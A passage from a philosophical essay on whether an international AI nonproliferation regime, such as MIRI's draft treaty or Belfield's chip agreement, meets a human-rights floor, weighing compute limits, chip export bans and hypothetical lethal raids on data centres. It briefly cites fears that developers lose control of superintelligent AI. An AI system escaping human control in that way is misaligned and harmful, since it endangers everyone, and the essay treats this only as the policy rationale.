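# Human-rights floors for an AI nonproliferation regime

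## What is an AI nonproliferation regime, and what would a moral floor for it be?

An AI nonproliferation regime is a set of rules, with some means of enforcing them, meant to stop dangerous AI capabilities, or the equipment and know-how for building them, from spreading to more states or groups. The idea comes from nuclear policy. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states count as nuclear-weapon states and every other member promises not to acquire such weapons. Writers on AI have borrowed much from that treaty, including its most awkward feature, that some states may hold or supervise what others may not have. An exclusive regime like this has member states but also affects outsiders.

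An AI nonproliferation regime would give its members a lot of power over people who never agreed to it. The moral minimum it must meet before it can claim any right to make rules depends partly on what the proposals contain and why people want them.

### Why limit who can build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour limits on these systems fear different things. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about rival states racing for dominance and developers losing control of their systems, but they argue for nonproliferation mainly because terrorists could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. On that view, the spread itself is dangerous, because each additional group with the capability might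 use it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, start from a different fear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that whoever builds superintelligence with anything like present methods will probably lose control of it, and that everyone may die as a result. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They therefore insist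 that a halt must cover every country, including those that never signed.

### Chips, data centres and a few thousand people

Policing AI purely as software would be hopeless, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but a single cluster of a few chips is enough to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest openly released models, which are the numbers learned in training, take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A regime therefore does best to step in before training, while a project still needs a very large, power-hungry building full of scarce hardware.

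Only a few companies make that hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States,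 against about 10% in China.

Controlling chips would still not be enough, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's researchers would therefore restrict some research as well. Their plan relies on there being few people who can advance the frontier, a number Scher puts at thousands or tens of thousands. He also expects AI systems to do much of this research before long, which would make the restrictions harder to enforce because copied programs are harder to find than scientists.

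The size of the cluster that needs watching matters morally as well as technically, because it determines how many people the regime has to monitor. Scher and colleagues would supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, so few individuals would be affected. But they also estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and that the size of cluster worth watching falls with it. At that rate, the limit would drop to about five chips after one year and below a single chip after three. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as sixtyfold a year, which would bring the limit down to one chip in about eight months. Eventually the regime would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves call morally undesirable. They would avoid this by restricting researchers instead.

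### Three designs

Belfield's proposal stays closest to the nuclear model. An International AI Agency, a counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety and security standards and check whether states meet them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that had not passed the agency's checks. A state that later complied could buy again. Belfield stresses that the ban would be narrow, covering less than 1% of high-end chips, and hard to wait out, since each new generation of chips soon makes a stockpile obsolete. He concedes that critics may see the same unfair divide they see in the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that could resent the restrictions. He also thinks China would probably not be in the agency at first, and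 he would like frontier training to move to a joint project of the United States and its allies, so the group of trusted states would start out fairly small.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence against rival states and nonproliferation against rogue actors. Deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on threats to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. For nonproliferation, governments would license sales of advanced chips and inspect the buyers, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models that the public can use. Chips could carry firmware that disables them in unauthorised countries. The aim is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The controls for keeping chips from terrorists would also hold back rival states, since their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore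 that buys chips under licence and reroutes them to China.

The MIRI draft, from November 2025, is the most detailed of the three and the most demanding. Its main provisions run as follows:

- The United States and China lead a coalition open to all states. The two of them, initially alone, form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council runs the monitoring.
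- Members ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer, and supervise runs above 10²². Smaller runs need no permission.
- Members move every cluster stronger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days, and restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or defeat the monitoring.
- Outsiders may not have AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised their use.

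Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, twenty times the upper threshold. A supervised run would need written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both on site. People could keep using existing models. If a state or group defied these rules, members could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks and, in the extreme, military attack.

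This draft would bar everyone, including the two leading powers, from building frontier AI, and in that respect it is more even-handed than the NPT. But control would be exclusive, because two governments would hold a veto over the thresholds, exemptions and inspections, and outsiders would lose hardware that members could keep under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race opens more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) covers other proposals, including an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the American plans of 1946 for atomic energy.

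### What exists today

No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing. It may be growing. By September, worry about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The result, Udinmwen reported in late November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), was a shared view that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work. The nuclear model is also under strain. The 2026 review conference of the NPT ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

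Past treaties also offer little guidance on how a ban should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. MIRI's researchers suggest some conditions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), but leave the details open. An outsider could reasonably ask how long a ban "until it is safe" would last.

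The nearest thing to a working AI nonproliferation regime is the US system of export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go to certain countries or users. In October 2022 the United States placed such controls on advanced AI chips, chiefly to limit China's access, and several allies that make the chips or the machines used to make them later joined in. Belfield calls this the beginning of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". In 2024 he reported that most assessments found smuggling small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. The regime also rests on one country's law, and the people it keeps from buying chips had no part in making that law. The way the United States sorts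 countries under these rules raises further problems.

### The right to rule

The quality that would make any of these arrangements more than the strong giving orders to the weak is usually called legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) offers a definition suited to international bodies, under which an institution is legitimate when it has the right to rule. This means the right to make rules and to try to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. If an institution has that right, people have some reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they would not have chosen the rule, much as a club member has reason to follow a club rule she thinks silly.

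Buchanan and Keohane separate the normative question of whether an institution has the right to rule from the sociological question of whether people believe it does. A US–Chinese pact on AI could have that right even if people hated it, and being popular would not be enough to give it the right.

Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People disagree deeply about what a just world order would look like, so if only fully just institutions deserved support, hardly any would get it. Progress towards justice also requires institutions that work. A regime could therefore share the benefits of AI unfairly and still have the right to stop a dangerous training run.

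Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is a poor test of a regime's legitimacy, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and because requiring universal consent would give tyrannies a veto. Weak democracies often cannot realistically stay out, so their consent is not fully voluntary. The MIRI draft raises the same problem. Its designers expect most states to join under the influence of the two great powers, and mention economic sanctions for cases where inducements fail, so a government's signature would be weak evidence that the regime is legitimate.

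Buchanan and Keohane offer three criteria for legitimacy in place of consent. Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all in violating the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit requires that it deliver goods people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would deliver much more. Institutional integrity requires that it not depart flagrantly from its own procedures or professed goals. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies like the World Trade Organization, which generally do not use force. A regime that keeps missiles in reserve claims more authority than a trade body does, so these criteria look like the minimum it should meet.

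### A floor, as against a cost

With AI, comparative benefit could override every other moral consideration. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. With some eight billion people alive, a measure that cut this risk from 10% to 9.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. A planner who considered only the expected number of lives saved and lost would approve the measure even if it killed a million innocent people.

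A floor is a moral minimum that benefits elsewhere may not outweigh, at least in ordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues list the downsides of their agreement: forgone uses of AI, loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and losses to industry and financial markets. These are ordinary downsides, which a large enough gain in safety justifies. Starving a population to make its government give up a data centre, or jailing scientists without trial, does not belong on that list. A regime that persists in such things is not even minimally acceptable morally, however much it improves safety.

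The floor is deliberately low. Buchanan and Keohane name physical security, liberty and subsistence as rights that nearly all accounts of human rights include, but what else belongs on the list is still disputed. Respecting these rights does not commit a regime to promoting them everywhere, or to giving everyone advanced AI. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it is able to carry it out. The word "persist" also matters, because officials who stop an abuse and repair it are in a different position from those who continue it.

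Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to this floor, because they treat their criteria as presumptive. An institution that fails one or two of them might still count as legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if the situation without it would be grim enough, and if it has the resources and political will to correct the fault. They say that success in liberalising trade, for example, would not excuse an institution that abuses human rights. Preventing extinction is a much stronger justification, and anyone who accepts MIRI's account of the danger will say that the alternative is grim enough. It is much harder to establish in advance that a council of two governments would have the will to correct its own abuses.

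## Which rights make up the floor, and must it be met first?

Killing or starving people obviously falls below a moral minimum. It is less clear whether an AI regime would fall below it by barring a physicist from her field or keeping a university from buying chips. Anyone who calls these restrictions violations of a basic right needs to explain what makes a right basic, and Buchanan and Keohane only sketch an explanation.

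### From interests to rights

They start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who explained rights by the interests they protect. On this view, a right is a set of duties and entitlements that gives someone's interest important protection if people honour it. Many interests are not rights. For example, a shopkeeper has an interest in her rival going bankrupt, but nobody owes her that. Someone who claims a right therefore has to name an interest, show that it matters enough to give other people a duty, explain why they owe that duty to the right-holder, and show that the interest would be much safer if they fulfilled it.

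A cleaner who works nights in an unlicensed data centre has a right not to be killed in an attack on it, and that right easily qualifies for the floor. A government that claims a right to its own frontier AI would have more trouble, mainly in showing that its interest is weighty enough to impose duties on everyone else.

On this account, human rights are the rights that give especially important protection to basic human interests against the standard threats to them in our world. Buchanan and Keohane do not define "standard threats", but they seem to mean the common, predictable ways people come to harm. Theorists who share this approach agree that physical security, subsistence and liberty qualify as human rights.

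Liberty here means at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations, which is narrower than the word suggests. It protects a programmer whom a government forces to work on AI more clearly than one whom it bars from that work. The definition also leaves out imprisonment without trial, but the floor comes to cover it as threats change.

The list is short because people who disagree need a standard that each of them can accept from their own point of view, which is also why legitimacy requires less than justice. If the list included multi-party elections, an agreement led by the United States and China would fail the standard whatever its terms. Buchanan and Keohane think the list should eventually grow, and they expect institutions to meet higher standards as people get clearer about the scope of human rights. For now, it doesn't cover some of the things outsiders are likely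 to resent most, and freedom from domination is the main candidate for addition.

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that the short list has no real foundation. Even if the theorists of basic interests agree, he sees no reason why anyone else should be bound by what he calls "a small clique of philosophers". He also thinks Buchanan and Keohane mistake disagreement for uncertainty. In his view, they write as though more clarity will settle which human rights exist, but people want different things and disagree even about whether a particular act violated a right.

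The first half of this objection seems weaker than the second. Few governments would say in public that foreigners have no right to life or food, so the list does not rest only on philosophers' views. But governments constantly dispute whether a given death was a violation, a lawful act of war or an accident. An AI regime would face such disputes after every raid, and a short list of uncontroversial rights would not help much to settle them.

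Karlsson Schaffer suggests that international courts, or human rights practice more widely, would be a better authority. Buchanan later moved in that direction. In *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), he turned from moral theories of human rights to the system of international human rights law, and argued that legal rights need not copy moral ones. Buchanan rejected the "Mirroring View", which Besson, in *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, describes as justifying legal human rights solely by pointing to moral rights that already exist. Buchanan (2018) says he chose the law because it has become a common language for questions of global justice, and increasingly for judging whether states are legitimate. According to a Japanese article, *道徳的人権ではなく国際法的人権として人権は正当化されるべきなのか* (the title asks whether human rights should be justified as legal rather than moral rights), this meant replacing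 the grounding in basic interests with a method that allows several kinds of justification.

The legal route is attractive for an AI regime because courts and treaty bodies already argue about what these rights require in particular cases. Its drawback is that governments write the law. If the great powers agree to read a right narrowly, outsiders can still appeal to the older argument from interests.

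### What a regime does not have to do

An institution can respect a right by not violating it, or promote it by helping more people enjoy it. The floor requires an AI regime only to respect rights, so the regime must not starve people but is not obliged to feed them.

Buchanan and Keohane see two mistakes in duty dumping, which assigns an institution a duty it never had. It skips the hard question of how to share the burden fairly among individuals and institutions. It also leads critics to call the institution's failure to meet that duty a serious injustice, and to conclude that the institution has no right to rule.

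Suppose inspectors checking a data centre for forbidden training runs find that the government is using it to track a religious minority. They are the only foreigners in the building, and they have the logs. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, this does not show that the regime must stop the tracking, or that it loses its right to limit training runs if it does nothing. That would require showing that the duty belongs to the regime and not, for instance, to a human rights court or neighbouring governments. But if the regime had licensed the facility for that purpose, or had given the government the names, it would be taking part in the violation, which the duty to respect human rights is enough to forbid.

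The philosopher Henry Shue asked for more than this. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that every basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have already lost it. Institutions must divide all three duties among themselves, and a right that nobody protects gives people little. Shue's scheme does not itself require an AI inspectorate to do the protecting, but it makes it harder for member states to disclaim responsibility for the minority's security, because any duty the regime declines must still fall to someone.

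### New threats

Buchanan and Keohane expect the content of human rights to change because the threats to people's basic interests change, even though the interests stay the same. In their example, people have always had an interest in physical security, but a society that sets up courts and police creates new ways of hurting people. Protecting the same interest then requires due process and equal protection under the law, including a ban on imprisonment without trial.

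An AI regime would also create a new way for innocent people to be killed. Under the draft by MIRI's researchers, a council of two governments could decide that a building in a third country holds illegal chips and, in the extreme, order an attack on it. By the reasoning about courts and police, people put at risk this way should have new protections, such as a way to contest the suspicion before anyone acts on it. Buchanan and Keohane mention that blacklists kept by a UN Security Council committee can harm individuals, and the stakes would be higher with a list of suspected data centres. Due process for suspects is easy to overlook in the phrase "security, liberty, subsistence", but on this argument it belongs in the floor from the day the regime starts.

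The floor could also rise over time. If the clusters worth monitoring shrink as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, the regime might want to search homes within a few years. Privacy is not on the short list, but a power to search any household's computer would threaten liberty and security much as a police force without courts does.

Frontier AI may itself threaten physical security, which supports the case for the regime. If the fears behind nonproliferation are sound, the argument that protects the cleaner might also give everybody a right to have governments keep frontier AI in check. I don't think a catastrophe must already have happened to count as a *standard* threat, though this can be doubted. Presumably, anyone who thinks people had a claim to protection from nuclear war in 1960 would agree. If people do have this right, preventing catastrophe is no longer merely a benefit to weigh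 against rights, and it is harder to decide which rights must be met first.

### Does the floor come first?

Buchanan and Keohane first say that global institutions are legitimate "only if" they do not persist in violating the least controversial rights. Taken alone, this means that an institution that fails to meet the floor has no right to rule, however much good it does.

Four pages later they loosen this considerably. They write that minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity are better thought of as what the political philosopher John Rawls called "counting principles", meaning that the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. This makes legitimacy a matter of degree, so a regime that did enormous good and kept to its own rules would satisfy two of the three and might have a fairly strong claim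 even if its record on rights was bad.

They do not require the floor to be met before anything else counts, but they also do not treat the criteria as interchangeable. They excuse a failure only if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without the institution would be grim enough, and the means and will exist to correct the fault. Their example of an excusable failure is an institution that lacks integrity but gives important protection to basic rights. They give no example of one that keeps violating basic rights and stays legitimate because of its other merits. They also build the floor into the test of comparative benefit, since a rival arrangement counts against an existing institution only if the rival is itself minimally acceptable.

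The requirement to correct the fault is the most important part of the exception. An institution falls below the floor only if it *persists* in violations, and one with the means and the will to stop would probably do so before long. If the violations go on for years, that is good evidence that the means or the will is missing, and the excuse lapses. For violations of basic rights, then, the exception amounts to a grace period. Its length is not specified, which is a real gap, because officials can promise reform indefinitely.

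Karlsson Schaffer would give up on ordering the criteria. He reads the standard as a list of good liberal values that often conflict, so people have to choose between them by political judgment. He would prefer a thinner demand, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that those who hold power be able to justify it to each person subject to it. He also complains that Buchanan and Keohane never say *who* must benefit. In his example, a regime to stop irregular migration might suit governments in rich and poor countries alike while harming the migrants. His criticism of the missing order is fair. But requiring a justification to each person brings back something like the floor, because it is hard to see how an institution could justify itself to people it regularly kills for the benefit of others.

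Shue argued for priority more directly. He held that a right is basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. If others can credibly threaten to beat or murder a woman whenever she tries to vote, she does not really have the right to vote, and a starving person is likewise at the mercy of whoever controls the food. Sacrificing security for a less basic right is therefore self-defeating, because nobody can enjoy the less basic right without security. One might object that people in dangerous places do enjoy some rights some of the time. Shue would answer that they enjoy them by luck, without the social guarantee that makes something a right.

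This argument works well against a regime that would let people die to protect patents or a national lead in AI. It does not work against the argument from catastrophe, which weighs some people's security against other people's. To put the floor first in that case, its defenders must add that violating a right is worse than failing to stop someone else from violating it or causing a disaster. The distinction between respecting and promoting rights partly supports this claim. But a regime whose whole purpose is to prevent catastrophe can't say that others imposed that duty on it, so it has duties both to respect rights and to promote them.

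The floor should also be checked first for a practical reason: deaths in a raid are much easier to count than the benefit of an AI regime is to judge, provided that outsiders can find out about them. Judging the benefit requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has not happened, and how much larger that chance would have been without the regime. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that keeps withholding what outsiders need in order to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate, just as a buyer may fairly assume the worst about a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Inspectors of secret data centres will want to keep many things secret, some of them for good reason, but they should disclose how many people their enforcement has killed.

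### Standards that rise with power

Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, argues that one minimum for all institutions cannot be right, because some can do far more to people's lives than others. She bases legitimacy on autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their own lives and to share control of the rules they live under. An institution has more power over autonomy if it makes rules on more subjects, if those subjects are more sensitive, if the rules apply without a national parliament in between, and if their actual effects are larger. She sorts institutions into three levels, and at each one they must also meet the demands of the levels below:

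| Power | Example | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | International Telecommunication Union | Respect | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | World Trade Organization | Promote | A way for those affected to contest rules | Consultation |
| High | European Union | Protect | Representation through democratic states | Rights for individuals and states |

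All of them must also be transparent and bring comparative benefits. Scherz uses "promote" in a more modest sense than Buchanan and Keohane do, to mean that an institution must find out how its rules affect the human rights connected with its purpose and make a credible effort not to undermine them. "Protect" means having mechanisms to stop others from violating rights.

Belfield's proposal looks like a medium case on paper, since participating states would carry out the ban on chip sales through their own laws. But Scherz counts a rule as directly applied if a state has no realistic way to refuse it, and a country that depends on imported chips may be unable to refuse. The MIRI draft is clearly a high case, because foreign inspectors would approve or refuse individual training runs and the subject is as sensitive as any. By Scherz's standard, the regime would then have a duty to protect,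 so it would have to act if inspectors found the government tracking a minority, which Buchanan and Keohane's floor does not require.

Her standard may be too demanding here. She thinks powerful institutions work best as voluntary associations of democratic states, and she leaves open what to require when non-democracies are members too. An agreement to halt frontier AI would achieve little without China. Scherz faults purely democratic standards for being so demanding that no international institution could meet them, but a US–China council would probably fail her standard too. She does allow that an institution's purpose can change what it owes, since a court, for example, needs independence more than it needs to answer to voters. Preventing catastrophe may be another such purpose. But the relaxation for courts concerns accountability and does not permit violations of basic rights. At every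 level, including the lowest, she requires that an institution not persistently violate the basic rights of anyone it affects, including outsiders, and she lists no exceptions.

Erman (2018), in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, varies the standard by function instead of power. She proposes five principles that apply differently to making laws, making policy, implementing it and monitoring compliance. This suits an AI regime, which would do all of these at once. Electing the technical staff who count chips would be odd, but the council that sets the limits should have to show who gave it that power. Still, I don't think the ban on killing innocent people should vary by function. Splitting up the functions could also let monitors deny responsibility for a strike by saying that they only supply coordinates. Hilbrich (2021), in *Legitimacy as the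 right to function*, would widen the concept of legitimacy further to cover the many global bodies that neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations, but a regime with a military option would not be one of them.

Buchanan's view of legitimacy also changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, he defined legitimacy in 2002 as a criterion of minimal justice, so meeting something like the floor would be all that legitimacy required. By 2006, minimal justice was one of three criteria. In the 2013 book he proposed the Metacoordination View. Institutions help people to coordinate, but people first have to coordinate on which institutions deserve support, and public standards of legitimacy solve that earlier problem. Cruft's review of the book quotes his reason, which is that unless enough people converge, institutions can't do their work without "excessive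 costs in terms of coercive enforcement".

Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, conclude that an institution has no fixed criteria of legitimacy until a public process settles on them. Buchanan offers a list of counting principles, which Maffettone and Ulas read as suggestions for the people taking part. They add that the process should depend on circumstances. How critical the situation is, for example, may affect who takes part and how strict the moral limits on the process should be. This could endanger the floor, because if urgency justified consulting fewer people, frightened citizens of the member states might converge on a standard that tolerates deaths elsewhere. Maffettone and Ulas do say that not every convergence is acceptable. Buchanan and Keohane's older argument explains why, since they wanted the rights condition partly to stop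 democratic publics from ignoring the worst harm they do to people abroad.

### A regime that saves millions and kills some

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime cuts the chance of human extinction over the next twenty years from 10% to 1%. Its forces destroy unlicensed data centres in countries that never joined, and these raids kill about 200 people a year who pose no threat to anyone, such as cleaners, technicians' families and neighbours. With eight billion people alive, the regime saves 720 million lives in expectation and kills about 4,000 people over the twenty years, which is 180,000 saved for every person killed.

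A strong argument for the regime does not depend on the total, because each outsider also gains. About six billion people live outside the United States and China, so a typical outsider has less than a one in a million chance of dying in a raid, while the regime lowers her chance of dying in a catastrophe by nine percentage points. Almost anyone would accept that trade. The argument seems to answer Karlsson Schaffer's question about who benefits, and even Williams's demand for a justification to each person.

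But the deaths fall on people who live or work beside suspected sites, rather than on typical outsiders. Suppose there are 20,000 of these people and all the deaths are among them. Over twenty years, one in five of them dies in a raid. The regime lowers their risk from the catastrophe by nine percentage points but adds a risk of twenty points from raids, so it leaves them in more danger. Nobody could justify it to them as being in their interest, and they are the people a floor exists to protect.

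Much then depends on what the regime does after the first year. If it investigates each raid, pays the families, starts giving warnings, and brings the deaths down from 200 to 80 and then to 20, Buchanan and Keohane could reasonably call it a legitimate institution that is correcting a grave fault, and the right response would be to press for reform. If the number stays at 200 because officials have decided that that many deaths are acceptable, the violations are persistent. The officials will say, correctly, that the alternative is grim, but the other two conditions still apply.

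Suppose a 48-hour warning before each raid would save nearly everyone the raids would otherwise kill, but would give some developers time to move their chips, leaving a 1.5% risk of extinction instead of 1%. The extra half a percentage point amounts to 40 million expected deaths, so someone who counts only expected lives will refuse to give the warning. The exception, however, requires that no feasible alternative exist, and a regime that gives warnings and still removes most of the danger looks like one. Refusing to adopt it also shows a lack of will to correct the fault. A regime that refuses to give warnings therefore fails even a test that allows for emergencies, and it fails Scherz's test sooner. On an approach like Erman's, its monitoring branch might survive, but not if the monitors keep choosing the targets.

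Someone who reads the criteria as pure counting can still resist this, because the regime scores very high on benefit and 200 deaths a year is a low number for an institution that protects eight billion people. I think this reading fits the rest of Buchanan and Keohane's paper badly, but the words "counting principles" do permit it. The case is harder if the warning is removed, so that every gentler method fails and the choice is between the raids and a 10% chance of extinction. The exception then depends on whether the regime could ever correct the fault. Some people will say that the floor itself has to give way, while others will hold that certain rights cannot be suspended even in an emergency.

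People may still have reasons to do what an illegitimate institution demands, as Scherz points out. Criminal raids by the regime would not give anyone a right to build superintelligence. But outsiders would no longer have reason to obey a rule simply because the regime had made it, and an AI regime needs that reason badly. No moral principle picks out 10²⁴ operations as the point where a training run becomes too dangerous, so somebody has to draw the line, and others have to accept it even if they would have drawn it elsewhere. If the regime were illegitimate, a neutral country asked to hand over its shipping records, or to shut down a cluster slightly over the limit, could reply that it will judge the danger for itself.

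## Does denying people chips and AI models violate their human rights?

An AI nonproliferation regime could do most of its harm to outsiders by withholding technology. It could bar a state from training frontier models, refuse to sell it chips, deny its people access to models or cloud computing (chips rented over the internet), or cut off AI services they already depend on. Each measure raises a separate human rights question because the harms differ. A government barred from building a rival to the best American model loses much less than a hospital whose diagnostic software stops working overnight.

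A regime that forbids Nvidia from selling chips to a health ministry outside the agreement, when the ministry can pay and Nvidia wants to sell, does more than decline to supply a benefit. Members might argue that the floor asks them to respect rights, not to hand out technology, and that a shop doesn't violate someone's rights by refusing to sell her a television. But the ban stops two willing parties from trading, which is closer to blocking the road to the shop. In Henry Shue's terms, the duty at issue is the duty to avoid depriving people, which even the lowest floor includes. The ban may still be justified, and much depends on what people lose by it and how much danger it averts.

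### The rights to science and development

The human right that fits AI most directly is the neglected right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises this right for everyone, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) binds the states that ratified it to a similar right. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted this right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). In its reading, the benefits of science include knowledge itself as well as products such as vaccines, and people may take part in doing science as well as enjoy its results. The Committee notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration have "participate" where the English has "share". It also says that states have a core duty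 to ensure access to applications of science that are critical to health.

A state may restrict this right if it does so by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and in a way compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this to mean that a restriction must leave the core duties intact and that its harm to people must not outweigh its benefits. Where several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least. Governments keep these obligations when they vote in international organisations, so members of an AI regime could not escape them by acting through a council.

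This has less legal force than it seems to. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, describe the general comment as non-binding, so its influence depends on its legitimacy as an interpretation. China has ratified the Covenant, but the United States has only signed it. The least-restrictive-measure test is still a good one, because it requires checking, for each denial, whether a milder measure would have worked.

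The right to development is more contested. The UN General Assembly declared in 1986 that all peoples and individuals are entitled to take part in and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, report that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights includes this right, but that some Western states are reluctant to treat it as binding. They argue that trade restrictions that shut whole nations out of AI can obstruct human rights. They also ask whether some models will become so essential that denying access to them violates human rights, and compare this with arguments for a right to electricity or internet access. They leave the question open, partly because human rights scholars have criticised the habit of creating new rights.

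*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that access to AI is an emerging civil right, because people increasingly need AI for education, work and public services, and because developers trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge.

These claims are too disputed to make access to AI part of the human-rights floor. Rights already on the floor provide a stronger argument for access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that people have a claim to a technology, such as a drug during an epidemic, when it is the only way to secure a human right, and often when it is merely the best feasible way. They doubt that most ordinary uses of AI meet the stricter condition yet, though they mention forecasting extreme weather as a possible exception. They call this argument "capped" because it gives people no further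 claim once their basic needs are met. It therefore gives much stronger support to a clinic's claim to tuberculosis-detection software than to a government's claim to a frontier laboratory.

What counts as a basic need also changes over time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people may become entitled to better health care and schooling if AI makes them easier to provide. This matters for a ban meant to last decades. If everyone stops advancing AI, the standard of a decent life rises more slowly everywhere. If members keep advancing it but outsiders are not allowed to, outsiders fall further below the rising standard each year, although nobody has taken anything from them.

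### Barring a state from training frontier models

Of the four denials, this one restricts outsiders most openly, but it probably does the least damage to basic rights. Human rights belong to citizens rather than states, and citizens who can use good foreign models lose little of what they need for health or subsistence when their government may not train its own. The country's scientists lose part of their right to take part in science, and the limits a regime may place on individual researchers raise further problems. The country also loses some of its say over its development.

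These losses are real. The Committee warns that advising poor states to concentrate only on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between states. Under the draft by MIRI's researchers, applied science is roughly what everyone would be left with. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay free, and the technical body could authorise some medical training runs above the upper threshold. Because the same limits would bind American and Chinese laboratories, people in other countries couldn't complain that the ban itself leaves their country behind. That complaint would apply to Belfield's joint project, which would leave frontier training to the United States and its allies.

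Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, which would be milder than banning large training runs. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. If the danger is what they think it is, that is a fair reason for not choosing the milder measure, and a ban that applies to everyone looks like a justified restriction of the right to science that does not come near breaching the human-rights floor.

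### Refusing to sell chips

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales of chips or chipmaking machines to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues intend this partly as an incentive to join for countries that want to own or make chips without interference.

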